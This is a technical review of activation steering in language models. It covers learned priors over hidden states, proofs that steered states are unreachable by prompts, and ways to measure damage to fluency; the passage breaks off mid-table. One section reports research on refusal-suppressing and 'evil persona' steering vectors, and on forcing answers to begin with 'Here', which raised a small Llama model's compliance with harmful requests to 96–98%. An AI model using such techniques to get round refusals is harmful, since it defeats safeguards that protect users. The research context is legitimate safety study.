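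### A diffusion model as an estimator

Luo and colleagues dropped the assumption of Gaussian regions. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from noise, on hidden states instead, and called it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They recorded one billion hidden states from the middle layers of Llama 1B and Llama 8B as these models processed web pages, and trained a separate GLP for each model.

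Training works by spoiling real states. The program takes a natural state z₀, draws random Gaussian noise ε, and mixes the two in a random proportion t:

z = (1 − t) z₀ + tε

The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the natural state to the noise. To generate a new state, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps opposite to the direction the network predicts. These steps move it toward regions where natural states are common, even though no one has specified the shape of the distribution.

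Nobody can tell by looking at a list of 4,096 numbers whether it is a convincing hidden state. Luo and colleagues therefore compared 50,000 generated states with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far two sets differ in their means and covariances. Its formula for two Gaussians is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A set with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 and another with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 have a Fréchet distance of 1 + 1 = 2.

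For comparison, they computed the distance for states that a sparse autoencoder had split into features and reconstructed. They also computed it between two samples of real states, which gives a floor because finite samples never match exactly.

| Compared with real states | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real states (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP samples, largest version | 0.53 | 5.93 |
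| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP came closer to the real distribution than the autoencoder did for both models, even though GLP started from pure noise and the autoencoder started from real states. For Llama 1B, GLP's excess over the floor is much smaller, at 0.31 against 1.77 for the autoencoder. For Llama 8B, it is only about a quarter smaller, at 3.33 against 4.31. So the GLP for the larger model, which most of the steering experiments rely on, still differs noticeably from the real distribution. More training would probably help, since for Llama 1B the gap between GLP's training loss and its estimated minimum halves with every 60-fold increase in computing power.

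The Fréchet distance has the same weakness as a single Gaussian. The two clusters at −10 and +10 have a Fréchet distance of zero from a single broad cloud with the same mean and standard deviation. The Fréchet distance also compares whole sets, so it can't classify a single state. If steering moved every hidden state onto the same natural state, each steered state would be natural, but the Fréchet distance between the steered and natural sets would be large.

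Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated states along the two leading principal components. The two sets became hard to tell apart once the generation used about 20 steps. This adds little, because the plot shows only two directions out of 4,096, and the autoencoder's reconstructions also looked like real states in such a plot despite their larger Fréchet distance.

A stronger check is to measure how the reconstructed states affect the language model's predictions. Luo and colleagues mixed real states half-and-half with noise, reconstructed them with GLP, and put the results back into Llama 8B as it processed ordinary text. The model's cross-entropy rose by 0.051 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 5 per cent. With the autoencoder's reconstructions, it rose by 0.198 nats, which raises perplexity by about 22 per cent. When they used both on the chat version of Llama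 8B without retraining, the increases in cross-entropy were 0.086 and 0.222 nats.

They suspect that the autoencoder does worse because its reconstructions are further off the manifold. They may be right, but the test can't distinguish this from a loss of information, since a natural state from the wrong context would also raise the cross-entropy. A low cross-entropy shows that GLP's reconstructions are usable and keep most of the information in the original states.

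None of these checks establishes that GLP can distinguish a steered state from a natural one. Luo and colleagues use it to correct steered states, and mention only as an idea for future work that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual ones. GLP also processes each token's state without the surrounding text, so it can't detect a natural state that occurs in the wrong context. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model conditioned on text, layer and token position, which is a step toward testing whether a state is natural in a given context.

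### States that no prompt can produce

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) addressed the strictest of the three claims. They proved that, under certain assumptions, there is almost surely (with probability one) no prompt that gives a model the same hidden state as steering does. They wanted to know, for safety testing, whether harmful answers from a steered model imply that some prompt could put the model in the same internal state.

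A model has a limited vocabulary and context length, so it has a finite number of prompts, and these produce a finite number of hidden states at any token position. Because the space around these states is continuous, intuitively, moving one of them by an arbitrary vector will almost certainly give a state that no prompt produces.

The theorem needs more care because neither the hidden states nor the steering vector is arbitrary. It assumes that the feed-forward networks use a real-analytic activation function, such as GELU or tanh, which equals its Taylor series around every point. It also assumes that the weights are initialized at random from a continuous distribution and trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps. In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues showed that under such conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. Mishra and colleagues extended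 this argument to a model with the same steering vector applied at every token.

The proof fixes one prompt to steer and one candidate prompt that might match it. Let g be the squared distance between the first prompt's steered state and the candidate's natural state, so that a match means g = 0. As a function of the model's weights, g is real-analytic, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. For example, x² − 3x + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random draw from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 1 or 2. One setting of the weights for which g is not zero is therefore enough to rule out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, in some cases by switching off attention and the feed-forward networks so that each hidden state equals its input vector. Each candidate prompt then has zero probability of a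 match, and the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

A difference-of-means vector depends on the weights, so the proof also has to rule out that it always equals the gap between two prompts. It does so by requiring that the texts behind the vector are not all the same length and that there is no position at which all the texts on one side have the same token. A further theorem shows that if someone chooses a vector specifically to produce a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

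Mishra and colleagues write that all practical sets of texts meet these conditions, but the condition about tokens often fails if we take it literally. Llama models put the same start marker in front of every prompt, and chat formatting ends every prompt with the same tokens. Someone could probably repair this gap, since the conditions serve only to build an example in which g isn't zero.

Limited numerical precision is a more serious gap. The theorem is about exact real numbers, and Mishra and colleagues exclude the effects of quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits). But even ordinary models often store each entry in 16 bits. A hidden state with 4,096 such entries has 2^65,536 possible values, or about 10^19,728. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20,000 prompts that are 4,000 tokens long. These prompts outnumber the possible hidden states, so some must share a state.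 The counting argument therefore no longer rules out that some prompt produces a given steered state, though this doesn't show that one does.

### Tests on trained models

Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that match steered states in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that produced an evil persona. They mainly used SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the target state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

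SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models. With steered states, it failed at the first token every time. These failures are limited evidence because nothing comes before the first token, so that position has only one natural state for each token in the vocabulary. The test also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original.

When the researchers picked the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high strengths. The nearest natural state can still be very far away, so this result doesn't establish that the steered states remain close to the original ones, as the researchers describe them. Suppose the state for another token is 5 away from the original, at right angles to the steering vector. Steering by 100 puts the steered state 100 away from the original and √10,025,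 or about 100.1, away from the other. The original would remain the nearer of the two at any strength.

The researchers also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of harmful questions with steered answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model complied more often, as it does under steering, but its hidden states moved away from the steered ones. The researchers conclude that prompting and steering work differently inside the model. Total distance is a poor test of this, though, because 64 examples change much more about a hidden state than the tendency to refuse. In another test, the Llama model followed an instruction to copy a steered answer word for word, but its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones. The researchers point out that none of these searches could be exhaustive.

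The copying test also shows that a prompt can reproduce a steered model's text without reproducing its hidden state. Forcing the first word of the answer can do the same. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 16 per cent of 572 harmful requests without intervention, 98 per cent under steering, and 96 per cent when the researchers forced its answer to begin with "Here".

### Unreachable states can be arbitrarily close

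The theorem doesn't give the distance from a steered state to the nearest reachable one. Its argument works for any fixed steering strength other than zero, even a billionth of the usual one. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Reachable states aren't packed that densely, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to one.

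For the same reason, the theorem can't explain why strong steering ruins text. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to a hidden state would also make it almost surely unreachable, yet the model would write the same sentence as before. A prompt of random characters produces states that are reachable by definition, but the model may well continue it with nonsense.

In the persona experiment, Llama-3.2-1B gave readable but nasty career advice at a strength of 1. Mishra and colleagues found that the Llama and Gemma models produced garbage at a strength of 2. The theorem does not distinguish between the two strengths.

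## How is the damage to the text measured?

A reader can quickly recognise incoherent text, but comparing thousands of steered outputs requires a numerical score. Most papers start with perplexity, a term they use for two different measurements.

### Two quantities called perplexity

In one version, the researcher takes text that people wrote and measures how well the steered model predicts it. The model writes nothing itself. We can call this fixed-text perplexity. In the other version, the steered model writes a response, the researcher switches steering off, and the unsteered model scores what the steered one wrote. We can call this generated-text perplexity. With q for the steered model's probabilities and p for the unsteered model's, the two losses are

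fixed text: average of −ln q(next token), over human text

generated text: average of −ln p(next token), over the steered model's text

and the perplexity is e raised to the loss in each case.

Fixed-text perplexity detects whether steering has made a model worse at predicting ordinary language. The steered and unsteered models process the same human-written text, so any difference must come from steering, and the settings used for generating text play no role. After each prediction, however, the model receives the next word of the human text, whatever it would have written itself, so this measure can't show whether the model would fall into a loop after ten words of its own writing. Generated-text perplexity does cover the text a user would see, but it measures how probable that text is under the unsteered model, which can differ from how good the text is.

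Some papers report the loss and others the perplexity. A change in loss multiplies the perplexity by e raised to that change. A rise of 0.2 nats per token therefore increases perplexity by about 22% (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22), whatever its starting value, and a rise of 0.69 doubles it.

### Activation addition on fixed sentences

Turner and colleagues ran the fixed-text test on GPT-2-XL in 2023. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. The steering vector was the difference between the hidden states for "weddings" and a blank space, added at layer 16 with a strength of 1. For comparison, they prompted the unsteered model by placing the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The table gives the ratio of each method's perplexity to the unmodified model's, so values below 1 mean better predictions.

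| Sentences | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Related to weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Both methods improved predictions of wedding sentences by similar amounts. Steering left the unrelated sentences almost unchanged, while the prompt raised their perplexity by 13%. Turner and colleagues conclude that steering does something other than insert an extra word. (The formula in their appendix has its minus sign outside the exponential, which would make every ratio negative. It belongs in the exponent.)

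The ratio of 0.994 is reassuring only for mild steering. The researchers used a low strength, applied the vector only at the first few positions, and left out predictions made at those positions. They also report that changing the hidden state at the last position reliably breaks the syntax. So the result can't be assumed to hold for methods that steer every token.

An average near 1 can also hide large changes in the probabilities of a few words. In a sample of about 500,000 tokens, steering made "bride" roughly five times as likely on average. "Image" had the largest fall, becoming about 30% less likely.

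### Why expected text isn't always good text

A more basic problem with generated-text perplexity is that repetition can lower it. In the earlier example, the unsteered model gave "My sister is getting married tomorrow" a perplexity of 4. Suppose that good writing stays at 4 however long it gets, and that steering makes the model continue "My sister" with "wedding wedding wedding" and so on. The unsteered model gives the first "wedding" a low probability, but language models assign higher probability to a word once the text has started repeating it. Using invented numbers, say the first "wedding" gets a probability of 1/1,024, the second 1/16, the third 1/2, and every later one 0.9.

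| Length of the loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 13.8 |
| 8 tokens | 3.9 |
| 20 tokens | 1.8 |
| 100 tokens | 1.2 |

From the eighth token on, the loop has lower perplexity than the good sentence, and its perplexity keeps falling as it gets longer. A researcher who picks the steering strength with the lowest perplexity may therefore choose one that produces loops.

Successful steering can also raise the score without harming the text. In another experiment, Turner and colleagues had models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and scored the continuations with davinci-002, a separate OpenAI model. For Llama-3-8B and negative reviews, steering with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%, and perplexity from 6.1 to 15.2. They call the cost in fluency partly unavoidable, because a cheerful continuation of an angry review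 is unexpected no matter who writes it. When they used a love–hate vector on the same model to make text less toxic, perplexity went only from 6.3 to 6.7. (The strengths may have differed, so the task need not explain the whole gap.)

A successful change of tone made the score worse in the film-review test, but it can improve the score when the reference is different. Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it toward honesty or compassion. They scored its responses by their loss under the unsteered model, which was given a prompt asking for the good behaviour. The better the steering worked, the more the responses resembled what this reference model would have written. On Llama-3.3-70B, the loss was lowest near the best settings for five of the six combinations of method and trait. The pattern was less clear on Qwen3.6-27B.

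Perplexity also fails to detect off-topic text when the scoring model sees only the response. A fluent paragraph about weddings gets the same perplexity whether the user asked about weddings or about sorting a list.

### Templates, truncation and sampling

The same text can have a different perplexity depending on how it is scored. Chat models learn from conversations formatted with a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. A researcher can score a response with the template and the question in front of it, or on its own. Suppose the response begins with "Yes", which has a probability of 1/2 after the question but only 1/1,000 with nothing before it. Leaving out the question then adds ln 500, or about 6.2 nats, to the total loss. This raises perplexity by 36% for a 20-token response, but only by about 3% for a 200-token response. So when responses are scored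 on their own, steering can raise perplexity just by making them shorter.

Truncating responses before scoring them makes their lengths comparable but can leave out damaged text. Herbster and colleagues scored only the first 50 tokens of each response. Under strong uniform steering toward compassion, Llama's responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the 1,024-token limit on generation. Many probably ended only because they hit the limit, and the score covered about a twentieth of each.

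The way tokens are picked also affects the measured damage. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, which lowers perplexity, and penalized repeated words, which suppresses loops. For their toxicity test, they took several competing results from an earlier paper, whose researchers used neither setting and scored fluency with an older model. Prompting has a perplexity of 54.3 in the toxicity results and steering has 13.8, but part of the gap may come from these differences in method.

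### A recent check on multi-value steering

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, describe their protocol in unusual detail. They steered Llama-3.2-3B's answers to questions about climate change toward one of four values, such as scientific accuracy or social justice. The steering vectors overlap, so pushing toward one value also pushes toward the others. Their correction changes the mix of vectors so that the push along the three unwanted directions is zero. This can require large coefficients whose effects partly cancel, so they checked whether the correction harmed the writing.

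The experiment compared answers to 50 questions without steering, with plain steering and with corrected steering. Steering moved the hidden state at layer 14 by about 15% of its length. To score the answers, the researchers removed the code that adds the steering vector and ran the same model on each response without the question or chat template. If they had left that code in place, the steered model would have been scoring text from its own distribution and could have assigned high probability to strange text. The scoring limit of 1,024 tokens had no effect because responses were at most 256 tokens long. GPT-4o also rated each response from 1 to 5 for grammar, flow, readability and lack of repetition, and was told to ignore the content.

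| | Unsteered | Plain steering | Corrected steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity | 2.27 | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Ratio to unsteered | 1 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Mean fluency (1–5) | 4.16 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Steering damaged the text slightly by both measures. The correction raised perplexity further but left fluency unchanged. With 50 questions, a difference of 0.02 in fluency is too small to show that the text got better or worse.

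Perplexities this low are partly a product of the method. The model always generated its most likely next token, and the same model then scored the answers. Apart from the effect of leaving out the question during scoring, the unsteered answers therefore consist of the tokens the model rates most probable, so almost any change would give a worse score.

A second comparison, on 100 questions, suggests that perplexity reflected content more than fluency. Pan and colleagues combined corrected steering with a written instruction to emphasise the target value. When they raised the steering from half the usual strength to full strength, median perplexity rose from 2.49 to 2.79, but fluency barely changed, from 3.99 to 4.01. Emphasis on the requested value over the other three rose by about a third on the paper's own measure.

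The instruction alone, without steering, also raised the median perplexity, from 2.19 to 2.32. Some or all of this rise may come from sampling rather than from the change in subject matter. The researchers sampled the prompted answers at random from the more likely tokens, which sometimes picks less expected ones, while the steered answers always used the most likely token.

### Repetition rates

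Because looping text can get a good perplexity score, it helps to measure repetition directly. A common method is to report the fraction of 4-grams (runs of four consecutive tokens) that repeat an earlier one. The eight-token loop "wedding wedding wedding …" contains five overlapping 4-grams, and four of them repeat the first, so its repetition rate is 80%. Its perplexity in the invented example was 3.9, slightly better than that of the good sentence.

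Herbster and colleagues measured the repetition rate within each response in conversations of up to ten turns. With uniform steering toward compassion, the rate rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. It stayed stable with one of their methods that steer only some tokens. In the honesty conversations, the rate stayed below 5% with every method.

A model can also repeat itself from one turn to the next. Herbster and colleagues measured this by counting 4-grams that had occurred in earlier turns, and sentences whose meaning closely matched an earlier one according to a separate embedding model. Both rates rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so only the difference from an unsteered conversation can be attributed to steering. A random string of words would hardly repeat at all, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that the text is good.

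### Judge models

The most direct automatic measure is a rating from another language model, called a judge. A judge can detect broken grammar, loops and contradictions at once, and it can rate text highly even if it assigns that text a low probability. But studies use similar names for ratings that measure different things. Pan and colleagues instructed their judge to disregard content, while Herbster and colleagues used a coherence score of up to 100 that included relevance.

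That second choice may have let tone affect the score. Without steering, Llama's coherence averaged 94 when the prompt asked for compassion and 88 when it asked for dismissiveness. Under uniform steering toward compassion at the best setting, it was 87. Dismissive answers may really be less relevant to an unhappy user, but the example shows that changing the prompt alone can lower the coherence score by six points.

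A judge's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Pan and colleagues used three wordings to ask a judge which of two responses placed more emphasis on a value. On the same 50 pairs, it chose the corrected response 40%, 48% or 66% of the time, depending on the wording. They also compared the judge with human annotators and found moderate agreement. Both checks tested judgments of emphasis, so they don't show how reliable the fluency ratings are.

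AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, combines quality and control in one score. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, who used it to test a network that generates steering vectors, describe the procedure. A user prompt might ask for an explanation of how to sort a list, while the steering target is to write in C/C++ syntax. GPT-4o mini gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: whether it follows the user's prompt, whether it follows the steering target, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

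3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero.

| Response | Prompt | Target | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on all counts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly clumsy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Fluent but off-topic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Gibberish about the concept | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

With the harmonic mean, a method can't make up for ruined text by expressing the concept very strongly, and fluent off-topic text gets no credit. But the combined score doesn't show what went wrong. On Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues list a score of 0.178 for difference-of-means steering and 0.731 for prompting. Any response without a zero on one of the component scores gets at least 1. So if the benchmark computes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages, at least 82% of the steered responses had a zero on some component.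 Those responses may have been broken, off-topic, or unaffected by the steering, and the strength may need to go up or down depending on which. The separate fluency score is therefore more useful than the total for studying damage.

### Benchmark accuracy

Perplexity and fluency ratings are unlikely to reveal that a fluent answer is wrong, so researchers also run steered models on tests with known answers. Turner and colleagues used 29,774 general-knowledge sentences, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", and checked whether the right word was among the model's top predictions. Adding their wedding vector made almost no difference to how often it was.

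Herbster and colleagues found much larger losses with stronger steering. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.2% without steering. Uniform steering toward honesty lowered the score by about 13 points. Their method of moving tokens to a target projection lowered it by about 16, even though it is meant to leave honest tokens unchanged. In the honesty scenarios, the judge still rated the coherence of responses under the two methods at 89 and 87, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt.

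These figures come from different answers, because the exam questions have nothing to do with honesty. According to Herbster and colleagues, the larger drop occurs because Llama's hidden states for neutral text often fall on the "dishonest" side of the boundary, so the method also steers text that needs no correction. The exam therefore detects damage on inputs that the other measures didn't cover. Under strong uniform steering toward compassion, accuracy fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

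### What KL divergence adds

Because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, it also registers changes to words that the model didn't end up choosing. It is closely related to generated-text perplexity, because at any one position the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected −ln p = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the steered model's distribution, which measures how varied its choices are. The second term measures how far those choices depart from the unsteered model's. Steering that makes the model monotonous lowers the first term, possibly by more than it raises the second.

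In the four-word vocabulary from earlier, the unsteered model gives "is" a probability of 1/2, and its expected loss on its own choices is 1.21. If steering makes the model choose "is" every time, the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. This isn't an improvement, because the loss fell only when the entropy dropped to zero, and the whole 0.69 is divergence.

Measuring the divergence between the steered and unsteered models doesn't fully solve the problem of loops. Once a loop starts, the unsteered model also assigns high probability to its continuation, so the two distributions become similar again and the divergence at later tokens is small. Averaging over a long loop would hide the damage, as it does with perplexity. Computing the divergence on fixed human text avoids this problem, but then the measure no longer covers the model's own writing.

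A large divergence can also be invisible to a reader. Turner and colleagues compared an anger vector with random vectors of the same length on dozens of prompts. The random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more, but text generated with them looked much like the unsteered model's.

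## What happens in the later layers as the displacement grows?

Steering acts in the middle of the network, but the damage to fluency appears in the output. The later layers in between can shrink the displacement, pass it on or magnify it, depending on its size and direction.

### Small displacements and activation plateaus

A natural hidden state often lies within an activation plateau, a neighbourhood in which the model's output hardly changes. A stable region is a larger area in which all states lead to nearly the same output. Heimersheim and Mendel described plateaus in GPT-2 in 2024, and two other papers mapped them in more detail later that year.

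Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state step by step from one prompt to another. One of their pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer for both prompts, A and B. Then they ran the first prompt again, replacing A with

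A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the hidden state after the last layer had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, this distance stayed low at first, then jumped, then levelled off. The model seemed to treat the mixture as one prompt or the other, with a narrow boundary in between.

For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the distance rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two states in each pair probably lie in the same region. But they scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line shows that the change was gradual but doesn't show how large it was.

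The jumps come from training. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights, and they became sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving the intervention from the first layer to the seventh in Qwen2-1.5B made the curves smoother, but they still jumped near the middle. Steering usually acts in middle layers, where the boundaries may therefore be less abrupt.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, instead pushed hidden states in a fixed direction, which is closer to steering. They took 100 steps of length 0.5 at an early layer of the smallest GPT-2, where hidden states have a typical length of 56. Some pushes went toward another natural state, and others toward random points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural states. On average, the output changed fastest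 at step 41 for natural targets and step 52 for random ones, which correspond to relative strengths of about 0.37 and 0.47.

The plateau was more pronounced when the displacement started from natural states than when it started from the random points. The random points have the same mean and covariance as natural states by construction, so a Mahalanobis or Fréchet distance would not distinguish them from natural states. The later layers evidently respond to some property of natural states that a single Gaussian does not capture.

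Giglemiani and colleagues found that the output distance rises linearly from the first step, with a slope that varies from case to case, and then steepens, so "plateau" is a slight exaggeration.

### KL divergence can create a step by itself

Both groups measured the L2 distance between hidden states near the end of the network. KL divergence would have been less suitable because its curve can have a plateau that the later layers did not produce. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-like curve even when they change the hidden state after the last layer.

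KL divergence probably starts flat and then rises steeply because of its formula. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 1/2, and a displacement changes the difference between their scores by δ. The KL divergence is then ln cosh(δ/2), which is 0.005 for δ = 0.2 and 0.43 for δ = 2, so a shift ten times as large makes the divergence 87 times as large. Near zero, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so it always starts flat. This pattern is therefore weak evidence for a plateau in the layers.

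### Which directions does the model resist?

One proposed reason that a model ignores small changes to its hidden states is superposition, the idea that the model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. The concepts' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active concept also adds a small component along the directions of others. The model would need to suppress this interference while still responding to real signals.

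If later layers correct errors in this way, they should respond more readily to a displacement along one concept's direction than to an equally large displacement along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They call this kind of correction feature-specific.

To exclude the effect of length, they rotated hidden states instead of adding to them:

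h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to h, rescaled to length one, so h(θ) always has the same length as h. In most experiments, the researchers rotated the last token's state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest distance that both directions could reach.

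They then rotated toward mixtures cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂ of two directions and fitted the results to

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions. With p = 2, the angles trace an ellipse, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as its ingredients do. With p above 2, the model resists the mixture more. For an equal mixture of two equally effective directions, the required sideways displacement, ‖h‖ sin θ, is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that of a pure direction. The last column of the table uses this formula.

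| Type of direction | Mean p | Extra displacement needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (gender, wealth, languages and others) | 2.42 | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | under 1% |

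The contrast between the groups is consistent but small. For difference-of-means directions, p stayed above 2 in six models from different families, and when the researchers varied the layer, threshold or measure, or used addition instead of rotation. When they gradually turned these directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The true effect may be larger, because the directions only approximate the model's own. In a small artificial network with known concept directions, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

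The model resists random directions more than the pure ones as well. At every angle, rotating toward the wealth or gender direction moved the later layers farther than rotating toward a random direction did, for at least 63% of the texts. A typical steering vector is a difference of means too, so it belongs to the type of direction that the model resists least. That makes steering efficient, but it also means that a model's tolerance for random noise says little about how much steering it can take. (The anger vector of Turner and colleagues had a smaller effect than random vectors, but in another model and by another measure, so the ranking may not be universal.)

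Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim allow that plateaus may have nothing to do with superposition. The plateaus could instead come from a general robustness acquired in training, or from a mechanism that moves states slightly off the activation manifold back onto it. If the second possibility is right, one could naturally extend the usual explanation of steering damage by adding that the later layers correct small departures from the manifold but not large ones. The experiments don't test this because they didn't measure distance from the manifold.

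### A bound on the KL divergence

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) derived a limit on how fast the output distribution can change beyond very small displacements. They wanted reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, and built a steering vector from 50 pairs of verbose and concise solutions. They needed the limit to choose a strength that would shorten the reasoning without ruining it.

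Let z be the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and z̃ the logits after steering with a vector v of length one. For a small strength α (Azizi and colleagues write γ), the logits change almost in proportion to it:

z̃ − z = αWv + r

Moving the hidden state a distance α along the unit vector v changes the logits by αWv + r. Here W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state, and r is the error of the linear approximation αWv. If the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of displacement, r has a length of at most ½Lα². The logits therefore move by at most aα + ½Lα², where a is the length of Wv.

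The next step goes from logits to probabilities. Define g(z) = ln Σ exp(zᵢ), so that each token's probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − g(z)). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖p̃) = g(z̃) − g(z) − Σ pᵢ(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)

which is the height of g above its tangent at z. The height starts at zero with a slope of zero, so it depends only on how strongly g curves. For a change of logits δ, that curvature is the variance of the entries of δ under the model's probabilities, which is never more than half of ‖δ‖². Integrating the curvature along the path contributes another factor of one half, and so

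KL(p‖p̃) ≤ ¼‖z̃ − z‖² ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

The first term on the right is the second-order bound on the divergence, which quadruples when the strength doubles. It becomes a poor approximation of the full bound as the other two terms grow. With x = Lα/a, the full bound is (1 + x/2)² times the first term. It is about 10% larger than the first term at x = 0.1, 2.25 times as large at x = 1, and four times as large at x = 2.

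To choose α, Azizi and colleagues set a divergence budget of 0.001 nats per token. They drop the fourth-order term, solve for the largest permitted α, and then multiply it by 1 − x/4 to compensate for the dropped term. This correction is positive only for x below 4, and once x exceeds 2, a larger budget gives a smaller α. The formula never permits a displacement longer than a/L.

The bound is less reliable in practice than in theory. Azizi and colleagues estimated a as the median over 50 hidden states, so for about half of those states the logits are more sensitive than the formula assumes. They estimated L from the curvature at the unsteered states. If a state is on a plateau, both estimates will be low there and won't reflect a boundary a little farther along. The derivation also considers a change to a single hidden state, whereas the experiments add the vector at every generated token.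 Attention in the later layers can then bring in displacements from earlier tokens, which the bound doesn't include.

The chosen strength still worked well. With steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 1,543 tokens per answer on a set of competition mathematics problems, down from 3,984, and its accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 88.8% without steering. A budget of 0.001 nats per token can allow such a large change because it adds up to 4 nats over 4,000 tokens. When the researchers raised the strength in steps to 0.5, accuracy eventually fell sharply, and they report that the fall began close to the calculated strength. This agreement depends on the choice of budget, since in the second-order range a budget ten times as large would have given a strength about three times as large.

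### A nine-token model of steering strength

The KL bound limits the total change but doesn't determine which tokens gain probability and which lose it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified language model. Its vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. The model has no attention or normalisation. It gives every context its own hidden state, which training can place anywhere, and multiplies this state by a matrix to get the logits. They also assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

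Because the logits are linear in the hidden state, the remainder r from the previous derivation is zero. Steering with a difference of means multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M is the token's log-odds, the average of ln p over contexts that express the concept minus its average over contrasting contexts.

The paper's example has nine tokens: the lowercase letters a, b and c, the uppercase letters A, B and C, and three Greek letters. Suppose we steer toward lowercase, with uppercase as the contrast. The paper leaves the probabilities open, so these are invented:

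| Context | "a" | "b" | "c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Any other | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The uppercase and Greek letters follow the same pattern in their own contexts. For the lowercase letters, M is then ln 20, ln 8 and ln 3.2. The uppercase letters have the same values with a minus sign, and the Greek letters have M = 0, because they are equally rare in both kinds of context. Starting from the uppercase context "ABB", steering gives these probabilities:

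| α | "a" | "b" | "c" | All uppercase | All Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
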